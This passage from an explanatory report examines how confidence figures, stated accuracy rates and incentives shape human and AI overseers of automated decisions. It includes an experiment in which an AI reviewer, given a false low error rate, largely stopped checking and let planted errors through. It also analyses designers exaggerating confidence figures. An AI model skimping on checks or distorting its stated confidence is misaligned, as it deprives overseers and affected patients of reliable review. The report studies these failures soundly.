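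Nobody has run that version with human participants, and people might defer more to a machine they know to be better. The answer key also contains mistakes. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database. Still, the calculation suggests that overruling a confident machine does more harm as machines improve, at least where all mistakes are equally bad.

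### Clinicians and pilots

Confidence figures also seem to influence how long professionals take to decide. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, judged whether ultrasound images showed healthy breast tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They worked first alone, then with the machine's suggestion, and then through three rounds in which they also saw its probability for each diagnosis.

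Clinicians took slightly but significantly longer when the machine's stated confidence was below 90% than when they saw a suggestion with no figure. They also trusted and agreed with the suggestion less. A figure of 90% or more made no significant difference to time. The fact-checkers showed almost the reverse pattern, saving time when the machine's confidence was high and spending no more when its confidence was low.

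One explanation is that the clinicians already had a suggestion before the figures appeared. They may have assumed that a suggestion without a figure was fairly confident, so only a low figure gave them new information. The fact-checkers had no verdict from the machine until they saw its figure. But images with low figures may also be harder for a doctor to read, in which case they would take longer even if no figure were shown. Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparison.

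The effect of high confidence is harder to interpret. Rezaeian and colleagues state in their abstract that high confidence scores substantially increased trust, but their analysis found no significant increase (p = 0.17). They also report that high confidence reduced diagnostic accuracy, and attribute this to over-reliance on a machine that was right about 80% of the time. The estimated drop was 1.5 percentage points. In the same model, a drop nearly six times as large under low confidence was far from significant, which suggests an error in the reported numbers. The result on time is more believable, but it comes from a small group in an online test with no patients waiting.

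In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a decision aid for pilots dealing with aircraft icing. According to Rezaeian and colleagues' summary, pilots who saw continually updated confidence information were less likely to follow the system blindly, and their trust better matched its reliability. A figure that changes during a flight differs from one printed beside a finished recommendation, because the change itself can prompt a pilot to look again.

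### When the confidence figure is wrong

The fact-checkers saw calibrated figures, but an overseer must often rely on the vendor's assurance that the figures she sees are calibrated. Suppose the claims system gives a group of recommendations 98% confidence but is right on only 90% of them. The reviewer, following the rule at the start of this section, spends 0.7 minutes on each claim and finds half of the errors. She expects to miss one error per 100 claims but misses five.

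Figures that are too low waste her time instead. If the machine displays 90% confidence but is right on 98% of claims, she spends 2.3 minutes on each claim rather than 0.7. The extra time prevents less than one escaped error per 100 claims. Preventing each error therefore takes about 200 minutes, twice the loss from an escaped error in this example.

An overseer is unlikely to notice by herself that the machine's confidence figures are too high. She checks the high-confidence claims least, so she can miss their errors, and each claim she approves after a quick look seems to confirm that the machine was right. An audit can reveal the problem with fairly little work. Experts could re-examine 100 random claims marked 98%. If the machine were really right on only 90% of such claims, about 88% of these audits would find seven or more errors, compared with fewer than 1% if the 98% figure were correct.

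Some designers have considered distorting the figures. If people give a machine too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might persuade them to follow it when they should. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, in their task, a designer who expected people to keep taking the figures at face value would show 100% whenever the machine's real figure was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. They predicted that this would raise accuracy to 74.7%, from 73.5% with honest figures.

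That gain lasts only while people believe the display. Once they had learned what the exaggerated figures meant, their predicted accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below that with the honest display, because they couldn't tell a 76% from a 99%. This prediction comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and does not estimate how long the learning would take. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, so they might have learned this quickly. A claims reviewer who hears about a few errors months later might believe the figures for years, and skim the claims marked 100% throughout.

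### Showing evidence instead of confidence

A confidence figure gives an overseer an estimate of how likely the machine is to be right, but doesn't help her check the answer. An employer could instead show her material relevant to the answer and leave out the machine's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in work much like that of the Google raters in the previous section.

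Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Researchers at Google DeepMind had built an assistant that searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. To measure its confidence, they ran it up to 50 times on the same sentence and took the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. These figures were fairly well calibrated.

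The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual raters working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right on 60.5%, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. As in the fact-checking experiment, people were more accurate than the machine only where its confidence was low.

The researchers then showed different parts of the assistant's output to different groups of about 72 raters each. On the 280 uncertain sentences, only the group that saw search results and quotations, without the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence, did significantly better than raters with no help. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that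 could be due to chance.

Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and its confidence, did even better when the assistant was right, at 84%. But when it was wrong they did significantly worse than raters with no help, so the display brought no clear gain overall. Every one of these sentences would have carried a "low" confidence label, which evidently didn't stop people from following the assistant.

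It is less clear how much of the harm came from the confidence figure. Raters who saw the full output without the figure also relied too much on the assistant, so the figure wasn't needed to cause overreliance. When the assistant was wrong, raters shown its verdict and confidence, but no evidence or reasoning, did significantly worse than unaided raters. Those shown only the verdict also did worse, but that difference narrowly missed significance, so the two displays may not differ.

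Jain and colleagues judged the displays by accuracy and did not compare how much effort raters made. Quotations might have encouraged raters to check more, or they might have saved raters a search and given them better material for the same effort. Either way, an overseer who sees only quotations can't just agree with the machine and has to reach her own conclusion.

By a later round, the raters had had more practice, and their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and the full display with verdict and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate than they were with no help. An employer who tests a display on new reviewers and keeps it for years could therefore make experienced staff worse at catching errors.

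## How a stated accuracy rate changes how much people check

The reviewer's screen shows the same banner for every claim, giving the system's accuracy as 95%. The banner can therefore only change how long she spends on claims in general and how much evidence she wants before she rejects a recommendation.

It makes sense to check a more accurate system less, so a drop in checking isn't necessarily a problem. Judging whether checking has dropped too far requires some idea of how much a given error rate justifies.

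### How much checking an error rate justifies

Lijo uses the exponential detection law to derive the rule that the previous section applied to confidence figures, with repair time added. Suppose a share q of claims is wrong, fixing a found error takes R minutes, and an escaped error costs c minutes of somebody's time later on. If the reviewer checks every claim for V minutes, and κ is again her mean time to find an error, the expected cost per claim is

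$$J(V) = V + q\left[(1-e^{-V/\kappa})R + e^{-V/\kappa}c\right]$$

The first term is her checking time, and the bracket holds the cost of an error that she finds or misses. Checking for slightly longer is worthwhile as long as each extra minute saves more than a minute elsewhere. The saving per extra minute is q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ, which shrinks as she goes on. Setting it equal to one gives the best checking time:

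$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If the error rate is below q†, even the first moments of checking cost more than they save, and she should approve everything unread.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The table shows what happens when a reviewer follows the rule but may be wrong about the error rate.

| True error rate | Rate the reviewer believes | Checking time per claim | Share of claims with an escaped error |
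|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.08% |

A reviewer who is shown a correct accuracy figure lets through the same share of errors whether the machine is wrong on 10% of claims or 1%. The more accurate machine saves her 11.5 minutes per claim, but patients see no improvement until its error rate drops below 0.85% and she stops checking.

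Overstating accuracy can waste a lot of time. If the reviewer believes the error rate is 1% when it is actually 10%, she saves about 12 minutes per claim in checking and repairs, but the extra errors she misses add about 46 minutes per claim later. The opposite mistake, believing the rate is 10% when it is 1%, wastes only about 7 minutes per claim overall. Her measured throughput would rise with the first mistake and fall with the second.

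An insurer also needs a lot of evidence before it can tell reviewers to stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 claims and find no errors.

Besides the assumptions in the section on speed, the model assumes that repairs always work and that the reviewer counts other people's minutes as if they were her own. This last assumption is the least realistic. If a missed error causes her only 60 minutes of trouble, her q† is 10%, and she has no selfish reason to check a machine that is wrong on one claim in ten. A reviewer who stops reading when she sees "95%" may have understood the number but have little reason of her own to check.

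Lijo also found that the exact formula failed with other detection curves, but proved that a lower believed error rate never calls for more checking, whatever the curve. The formula fails too if the reviewer stops as soon as she finds an error. In that case, slightly more errors escape as the machine improves, from 0.60% of cases when it is wrong on 30% of them to 0.84% when it is wrong on 2%.

### A test on AI reviewers

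Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic language model, checked short financial briefs written by a smaller Claude model. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies and contained either no errors or one wrong figure planted by Lijo. The reviewer could look up the correct data one line at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

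In 120 reviews, the instructions gave the true error rate. When the rate was 2%, the model checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5% it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% or more it always checked every line. Average checking therefore rose with the error rate, as predicted, but in 96% of the reviews the model made either no lookups or all nine, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

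Lijo then gave the reviewing model instructions that put the error rate at 3%, when it was actually 30%. Compared with its reviews of the same 40 drafts under the true rate, the model made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and it made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the model had the true rate. Each time an error got through, the model had not looked at any line that would have exposed it. The false rate therefore let errors through by reducing checking, and there was no sign that it made the model more willing to accept errors it had seen.

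A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

This is a preprint by one independent author, who prepared it with substantial help from Claude and fixed the design in advance but did not register it externally. The result also comes from a model doing arithmetic that its instructions had set up, but a claims reviewer has to guess the cost of a missed error, which someone else usually bears.

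As a human parallel, Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, taking 37.7 minutes on average. With GPT-4, 70.6% got it right, taking 30.9 minutes. But nobody gave the consultants an accuracy figure, and Lijo notes that they may have checked little because a wrong answer had few consequences for them.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse tool

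The best-known experiment on people who did receive an accuracy figure used professional recruiters. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a model in which a person either copies the machine's answer or makes the effort to check it and decides correctly. In a simplified version of the model, suppose a recruiter finds checking worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. She will check a tool that is right 85% of the time and get everything right, but she will copy a tool that is right 95% of the time and get only 95% right, so her decisions are worse with the more accurate tool. Lijo's model doesn't predict this drop, because it allows short checks that catch some of the errors.

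Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so each one had a right answer. The screen showed the candidate's name and buttons that opened parts of the application.

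Recruiters worked without AI on the first four applications. For the other 40, one group continued without it, and three groups each received recommendations from a different tool. The instructions truthfully described the tools as right in about 75%, about 85%, or more than 99% of cases. Recruiters learned whether they had decided correctly after each of the first 12 applications, but got no feedback on the last 32. Dell'Acqua analysed only those 32 and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

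The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the average of the group without one.

| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | 99% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20.2 seconds | 30.2 seconds | 18.8 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Decisions that agreed with the tool | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

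Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate tool, but about as long as recruiters with no tool. The paper's title is therefore misleading in suggesting that people fell asleep. The group with the weaker tool was the unusual one, spending 50% longer than people working alone. They may have been checking more thoroughly, or hesitating over recommendations that looked wrong. Judging by their clicks, they did not open significantly more of each application.

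The extra time also shrank during the session. Recruiters with the 75% tool took 12.5 seconds longer than those without a tool on the first half of the 32 applications, and 7.8 seconds longer on the second half. The job lasted about an hour, so the experiment can't show whether any of the difference would last over months of work.

The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups differed by one percentage point in how often they were right, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim depends on a second measure, a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence. A correct decision made with extreme confidence scores 10, a wrong one made with no confidence scores 5, and a wrong one made with extreme confidence scores 1. On this scale, recruiters with the 75% tool scored 0.21 points higher (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more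 control variables). They could have scored higher by being less confident in their wrong decisions, without making fewer of them.

Dell'Acqua also reports that the benefit of the weaker tool came from experienced recruiters. It raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who said they had considerable experience in hiring, and by 0.4 points among the rest. The 99% tool raised accuracy by 10.9 points among experienced recruiters and by 16.8 points among the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people thinking more independently, which helps with a poor tool and hurts with an excellent one. That is plausible, but the standard errors are large enough that both differences could be due to chance.

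According to the abstract, recruiters with the weaker tool learned to work with it and improved. The results from the 32 scored applications show no sign of this. Their advantage over recruiters with no tool was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. Any learning must have happened earlier, during the rounds with feedback.

### The tool on its own

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Collins (2024) compares the recruiters with the tools they used. The 85% tool would have been correct about ten percentage points more often if nobody had overruled it, while the 75% tool would have done about as well alone as it did with a recruiter. (Collins writes that recruiters with the 75% tool would have reached 85% by doing nothing, but 85% is the accuracy of the better tool.) Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like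 this one rather than look for ways to keep them attentive.

For every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% tool rejected about 26 recommendations and made about 11 fewer correct decisions than the tool would have made alone. A rough estimate from the published figures is that about 18 of these overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one and about 8 did the reverse, correcting roughly half of the tool's 15 errors. Even recruiters with the 99% tool overruled it so often that they did no better than the 85% tool would have done alone.

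The same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught about 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who got 28% of applications wrong by themselves. If they had ignored the tool completely, and their mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, they would be expected to agree with it about 61% of the time, but they agreed only 53% of the time. They may have deliberately contradicted it, or the agreement figure may not measure quite what it appears to.

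Collins is right that, on this task, human involvement did more harm than good when people used the better tool. It is fair to count missing the tool's error and rejecting its correct recommendation equally, because both led to a wrong interview decision. The result also undermines the case for choosing a worse tool to keep people alert. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that people who make an effort will be right, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so extra effort could do little to improve decisions.

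The conclusion does not apply to every kind of oversight. An employer can remove the recruiters only if the tool stays accurate on new applicants, and somebody has to keep checking that it does. An insurer's doctors may have information about treatment that the claims system lacks, and the law may require them to review denials.

### Separating the number from the machine

Collins's other criticism applies directly to the banner above the reviewer's claims. The descriptions of the 75% and 85% tools differed in more than the number. The 75% tool was said to have performed "well", made "some" mistakes and left the company "pleased", while the 85% tool had performed "very well", made "a few" mistakes and left the company "very pleased". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the percentages, because people seldom react differently to numbers so close together. Collins also expects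 the differences in time to hold up better than those in accuracy.

The tools also differed in quality. The 75% tool made more mistakes, and recruiters may have slowed down because its recommendations looked strange, regardless of what they had been told about its accuracy. In the eight rounds with both a tool and feedback, the 75% tool would have made two mistakes on average and the 85% tool 1.2, so recruiters had some chance to notice the difference. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an employer installs a better tool and truthfully says so, but it can't isolate the effect of the stated accuracy rate.

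Measuring the effect of a stated accuracy rate requires giving everyone the same recommendations and changing only the number. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) did this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. The instructions gave the model's accuracy on earlier data as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or didn't mention it. The figures were true and came from four different models, chosen because they made identical predictions on the 40 cases.

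People followed the model more often when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60% or 70%, but the experiment found little difference within either pair. This partly supports Collins. A number can change people's behaviour without adjectives, but a gap of five or ten points may be too small to have much effect. Participants who saw no accuracy figure behaved much like those who saw a low one, so an insurer that took down a "95%" banner might find that its reviewers overruled the model more often.

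After 20 cases, participants learned how accurate they and the model had been so far. The model had been right on 80% of cases, regardless of the accuracy stated in the instructions. The stated accuracy then had much less influence, explaining 0.7% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the model, down from 3.6%.

How much a stated accuracy rate continues to influence people seems to depend on how well they see the model perform. In a second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% still made people follow the model more after it had been right on every case, but the difference was no longer significant after it had been right on only 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared 90% with 50% and found that the stated figure affected how much people followed the model even after it had performed poorly. Claims reviewers rarely get a summary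 of how often the model was right, so the banner could influence them for much longer than the stated figure influenced the online workers.

Yin and colleagues also paid some participants in the first experiment 10 cents for each correct answer, which made no significant difference to how often they followed the model. But participants had no further evidence to look up, so they could not have learned much more by trying harder. In work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Lijo cites, people did weigh the effort of checking against what was at stake.

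Participants in these experiments had nothing to look up, which limits what the experiments can show about effort. Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, not how long they spent on a case, and someone can follow a model after careful thought. Their results show that a stated accuracy rate alone can affect whether people accept the model's answer. The recruiters spent longer checking when a tool was both worse and described as worse. Neither result establishes that the stated rate alone would make a human reviewer spend less time on a file.

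Overseers may see a model's stated accuracy alongside its confidence in a particular answer. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested the two together and found that the model's stated and observed accuracy generally influenced how often people followed it more than its confidence did, particularly once they had seen how it performed. If claims reviewers respond in the same way, a banner stating high accuracy could partly cancel the benefit of showing them a low confidence figure on a doubtful claim.

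### When a stated accuracy helps

Stated accuracy can also improve decisions. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), one of several works to ask whether it does, found no conclusive evidence by then on whether information about a model's performance helps users, or which users it helps. There was, however, some encouraging evidence from the military.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a combat identification aid in 2009. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal to a target, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder has failed. The soldier should therefore be less ready to shoot the more often the aid fails to recognise friends. In a simulation with 24 participants, the researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants the figure. Those participants adjusted how readily they shot more appropriately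 than those who had to judge the aid's reliability from experience.

For the claims reviewer, this corresponds to the threshold β from the first section, which depends on the machine's error rate. If she has no figure and gets little feedback, she can only guess what it should be. However, the soldiers' aid had one main weakness, which the participants knew about, whereas a claims system may be reliable on some types of claim and poor on others, and a single percentage doesn't show that difference.

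Suppose that four fifths of the claims are dental, where the machine is wrong 1% of the time, and the rest are for surgery, where it is wrong 21% of the time. The banner correctly shows an overall accuracy of 95%. With the costs in Lijo's example, a reviewer who knows only that number should check every claim for 8.9 minutes. If the banner showed a separate figure for each type of claim, she should spend 0.8 minutes on dental claims and 16 on surgery, or 3.9 minutes on average. The separate figures would cut her checking time by more than half, and about 0.85% of claims would contain an error she missed in either case.

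## How overseers game the figures

The reviewer can change the figures that describe her own work, sometimes without working any better, though she can't change the machine's confidence or its stated accuracy. Two well-known laws predict that people will do this. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell added in 1976 that using an indicator to make decisions also corrupts the process it was meant to monitor. If an insurer promotes people by claims cleared, Goodhart's law predicts that the count will stop showing who works well, and Campbell's law predicts that the reviewing itself will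 get worse. Both laws concern figures that somebody uses to make decisions, so they predict little about a counter that only the reviewer sees.

### Two tasks and one bonus

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains where the effort goes, which neither law does. It models a worker with several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. In the model, a bonus makes her try harder, but it also affects how she divides her effort. If only one of two tasks earns a bonus and both compete for the same hours, she will move effort to that task.

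Suppose a reviewer has to clear claims and catch errors. She needs half a minute to open and close a claim even if she reads none of it, and any checking takes extra time. As in earlier examples, 5% of recommendations are wrong and she takes one minute on average to find an error. The queue never runs out, and the insurer pays her 10 cents for each claim cleared.

If she reads nothing, she earns 20 cents a minute. Checking is most productive when she starts on a claim, and she then finds one error every 20 minutes. Checking therefore pays only if the insurer adds a bonus of more than $4 for each error caught. The table shows what she would do in a 480-minute day if she cared only about her pay.

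| Bonus per error caught | Checking time per claim | Claims cleared | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $4 | 0 seconds | 960 | 0 | 48 |
| $5 | 11 seconds | 700 | 5.9 | 29.1 |
| $10 | 31 seconds | 470 | 9.5 | 13.9 |
| $50 | 47 seconds | 372 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

A small bonus for accuracy has no effect while the insurer also pays for speed. The smallest bonus that works rises as the machine improves. If the machine errs on 1% of claims, the bonus has to exceed $20. If the insurer can also confirm only one in ten of the errors the overseer catches, it has to exceed $200.

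*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a related result for pay based on the accuracy of submitted answers. Someone who submits the AI's answers unchecked already scores well, so correcting them adds little to her score. With a fixed payment per correct answer and a risk-neutral worker, the pay needed to keep her checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated formulas based on accuracy can't stop the required pay from growing without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes that workers know p and care only about pay and effort, but many doctors and reviewers presumably care about other things too.

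As with planted threats at airports, the insurer would also have to count false alarms, or reviewers could collect the bonus by rejecting everything.

Holmström and Milgrom's answer is that an employer should sometimes pay no bonus even on a task it can measure perfectly. In the version of their model where only one task has a usable measure, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - sB_2}{1 + r\sigma^2 k}$$

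Here B₁ is the value to the employer of slightly more effort on clearing claims, B₂ is the same for checking, and s is how much checking the reviewer gives up for each extra unit of clearing. The denominator makes the bonus smaller if the reviewer dislikes risk (r), the count is noisy (σ²), or extra effort quickly becomes unpleasant (k). When the lost checking is worth more than the extra clearing, the numerator is negative, and an employer that can't charge reviewers for clearing claims should pay them a flat wage.

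This works only if the reviewer will do a reasonable amount of checking without a bonus. The model covers honest changes of effort as well as gaming. For example, a reviewer who checks for 11 seconds because the insurer pays her to hurry may be doing what her employer asked.

### Targets in English hospitals

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how some ambulance staff and hospital trusts altered records when the English health service tied managers' careers to published targets in the early 2000s. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some services, far more recorded response times fell just under eight minutes than just over, and inspectors found that some staff had changed the times. The National Audit Office found that nine hospital trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000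 patient records.

At Bristol Eye Hospital, staff met the waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. Staff did not need to falsify records to meet the target, and the case closely fits the two-task model.

Bevan and Hood distinguish this distortion from two other patterns. In a threshold effect, people do just enough to reach the target, and the best performers have no reason to do more. In a ratchet effect, people hold back this year because a good result would raise next year's target. If an insurer questioned every approval made in under 30 seconds, a threshold effect would produce a cluster of approvals at 31 or 32 seconds.

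Reported waiting times fell sharply under the regime, and some of the improvement was real, but the auditing was too patchy for Bevan and Hood to tell how much. Their evidence shows that gaming happened and sometimes injured people, but not how common it was. Managers also risked dismissal if they missed the targets, so the results apply to figures tied to rewards or penalties and tell us little about figures that are only displayed.

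### Manufactured activity

Workers can raise a measure of their activity by doing work that nobody needs. The best-known recent cases are leaderboards at Meta and Amazon that ranked employees by how much they used AI. AI use is usually measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long. These employees were not formal overseers, but developers who set AI agents to work are supposed to check the results, which the leaderboards did not measure.

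| | Claudeonomics (Meta) | KiroRank (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it | One employee | A group of employees |
| What it ranked | Tokens used | Activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding platform |
| Rewards | Titles such as "Token Legend" | Internal badges |
| How it ended | Its creator took it down in April 2026 | Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026 |

The Information, a technology news site, first reported on Meta's leaderboard. The leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees and recorded over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). The top user accounted for 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average. Some employees kept AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

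The leaderboard disappeared two days after the report. A notice on it gave the sharing of its data outside the company, rather than gaming, as the reason. Meta told Munis that it had not asked for the removal. A separate official dashboard of engineers' token use already existed.

Meta's management had given workers reasons to care about such figures, announcing that "AI-driven impact" would count in performance reviews. Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment* adds that workers could receive labels such as "AI Native" based on how far they had adopted the technology. Token use was also among hundreds of indicators in Meta's performance management system, according to *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, 龙's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

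In September 2026, Meta changed its guidance for engineers to say that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Meta called this a clarification and said it had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance evaluations, although some employees remembered otherwise. 龙 reports that under the guidance, managers should look at the quality of people's output, the complexity of the problems they take on and how fast they work. Speed therefore still counts at Meta, and AI agents now help with 93% of its code changes.

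Amazon aimed for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some employees were inflating their token counts with MeshClaw, an internal tool that creates AI agents. Amazon said the figures played no part in performance reviews, but The Decoder's article *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* quotes an employee who disagreed, saying "Managers are looking at it."

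Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026). Accounts of the reason differ. Amazon's internal announcement said the leaderboard had met its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that it had been built with "good intentions" but created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Employees told 404 Media they suspected that Amazon closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged waste, and some admitted cheating.

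Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that one Amazon employee started cheating on the leaderboard, KiroRank, after management said in a performance review that they used AI too little. Employees could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, according to the article. The employee called maximising the number "the most fun I've had at work". Amazon's spokesperson said that KiroRank was never a formal or approved tool and that the company doesn't use AI usage as a performance metric.

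This is good evidence that some people gamed the figures, since several admitted it and Amazon's management told staff to stop using AI for its own sake. But none of the reports estimates how many employees ran pointless tasks or what share of the tokens they wasted, and the top user at Meta may have been doing useful work. It's also hard to tell whether people wanted a better rank or feared a bad review. Badges and titles are minor rewards, but an employee who has just been told she uses AI too little also has reason to worry about her review.

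Not all of the extra token use was gaming. An engineer who uses AI on a task she could do faster by hand, because her manager has told her to use it more, is following a bad instruction. She would be gaming the figure if she set an agent to work on something nobody wants.

Amazon replaced raw token counts with "normalised deployments", which track engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. In October 2026, it published a memo to its software engineers that called its AI metrics "deeply flawed" but defended using them with care. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo covers counts of code changes and code reviews as well as tokens. A count of code reviews measures how much work reviewers check, and AI now writes much of that work.

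The memo argues that these metrics have correlated well with the results that matter and should keep doing so for some time. Goodhart's law is about this kind of correlation. Teams that adopted AI because it suited their work may have produced more, but that doesn't mean a team will produce more if it uses more tokens to satisfy a manager. But Amazon saw at least some of the correlation when employees already knew about the figures, so gaming evidently hadn't destroyed it. Tilo reports that the memo tells managers to check whether the heaviest users are delivering more, which is a sensible way to look for waste. The memo also invites engineers to explain where AI doesn't help them, which should reduce the need for gaming.

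An overseer can fake signs of care in much the same way. Suppose an insurer worries that reviewers approve everything, and asks each of them to reject at least 5% of recommendations. Ann, who reads nothing, can reject five in every 100 at random. If five of the 100 are wrong, she will catch 0.25 errors on average and reject 4.75 correct recommendations. Her override rate will look better, but patients will be slightly worse off than when she approved everything. She could also leave each file open while she does something else, or change a comma in an AI-written report so that the software records an edit.

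### Agreement with the machine

An employer can also reward staff for agreeing with the machine. The best-documented case is naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth that managed care for older Americans recovering from serious illness. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Staff followed each patient's progress and helped decide when to refer the case to a company doctor, who could end payment.

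Ross and Herman (2023), in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, reported from internal documents and interviews that managers set staff a target of keeping rehab stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later tightened it to 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, which leaves almost no room for judgement about a single patient. A case manager could still balance a long stay with a short one if the company judged her on an average.

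UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the prediction was a guide to the care a patient might need, and that coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Even if this is true of the formal decision, the reported target could still exist. If case managers choose which cases to send to a doctor, and when, the target can affect patients before the doctor sees the file.

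Most of this is not gaming. A case manager who refers a patient for discharge on the predicted day is following the target, however bad the result, so Ross and Herman's reporting is mainly evidence of a harmful instruction. She would be gaming the target if she changed a recorded date, or ended one patient's stay early so that another could stay longer while her average stayed on target. Trading one stay against another is harder to condemn, since she may be protecting the sicker patient.

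The target also makes the evidence on whether the algorithm works unreliable. If staff end patients' stays when the algorithm predicts, its predictions will look very accurate even if patients still needed care. The company could then cite that accuracy as a reason to follow the algorithm more closely. A valid test would compare the predictions with the lengths of stay chosen by staff who hadn't seen them.

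Measured rates are available only for denials. *Refusal of Recovery* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while naviHealth took on more of the work. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices. Pressure to follow the algorithm could explain the rise, but so could other policy changes, and the rates don't show how many denials were wrong. A lawsuit against the company claims that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. But it also claims that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients probably have the strongest cases.

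### Behaviour shaped to a score

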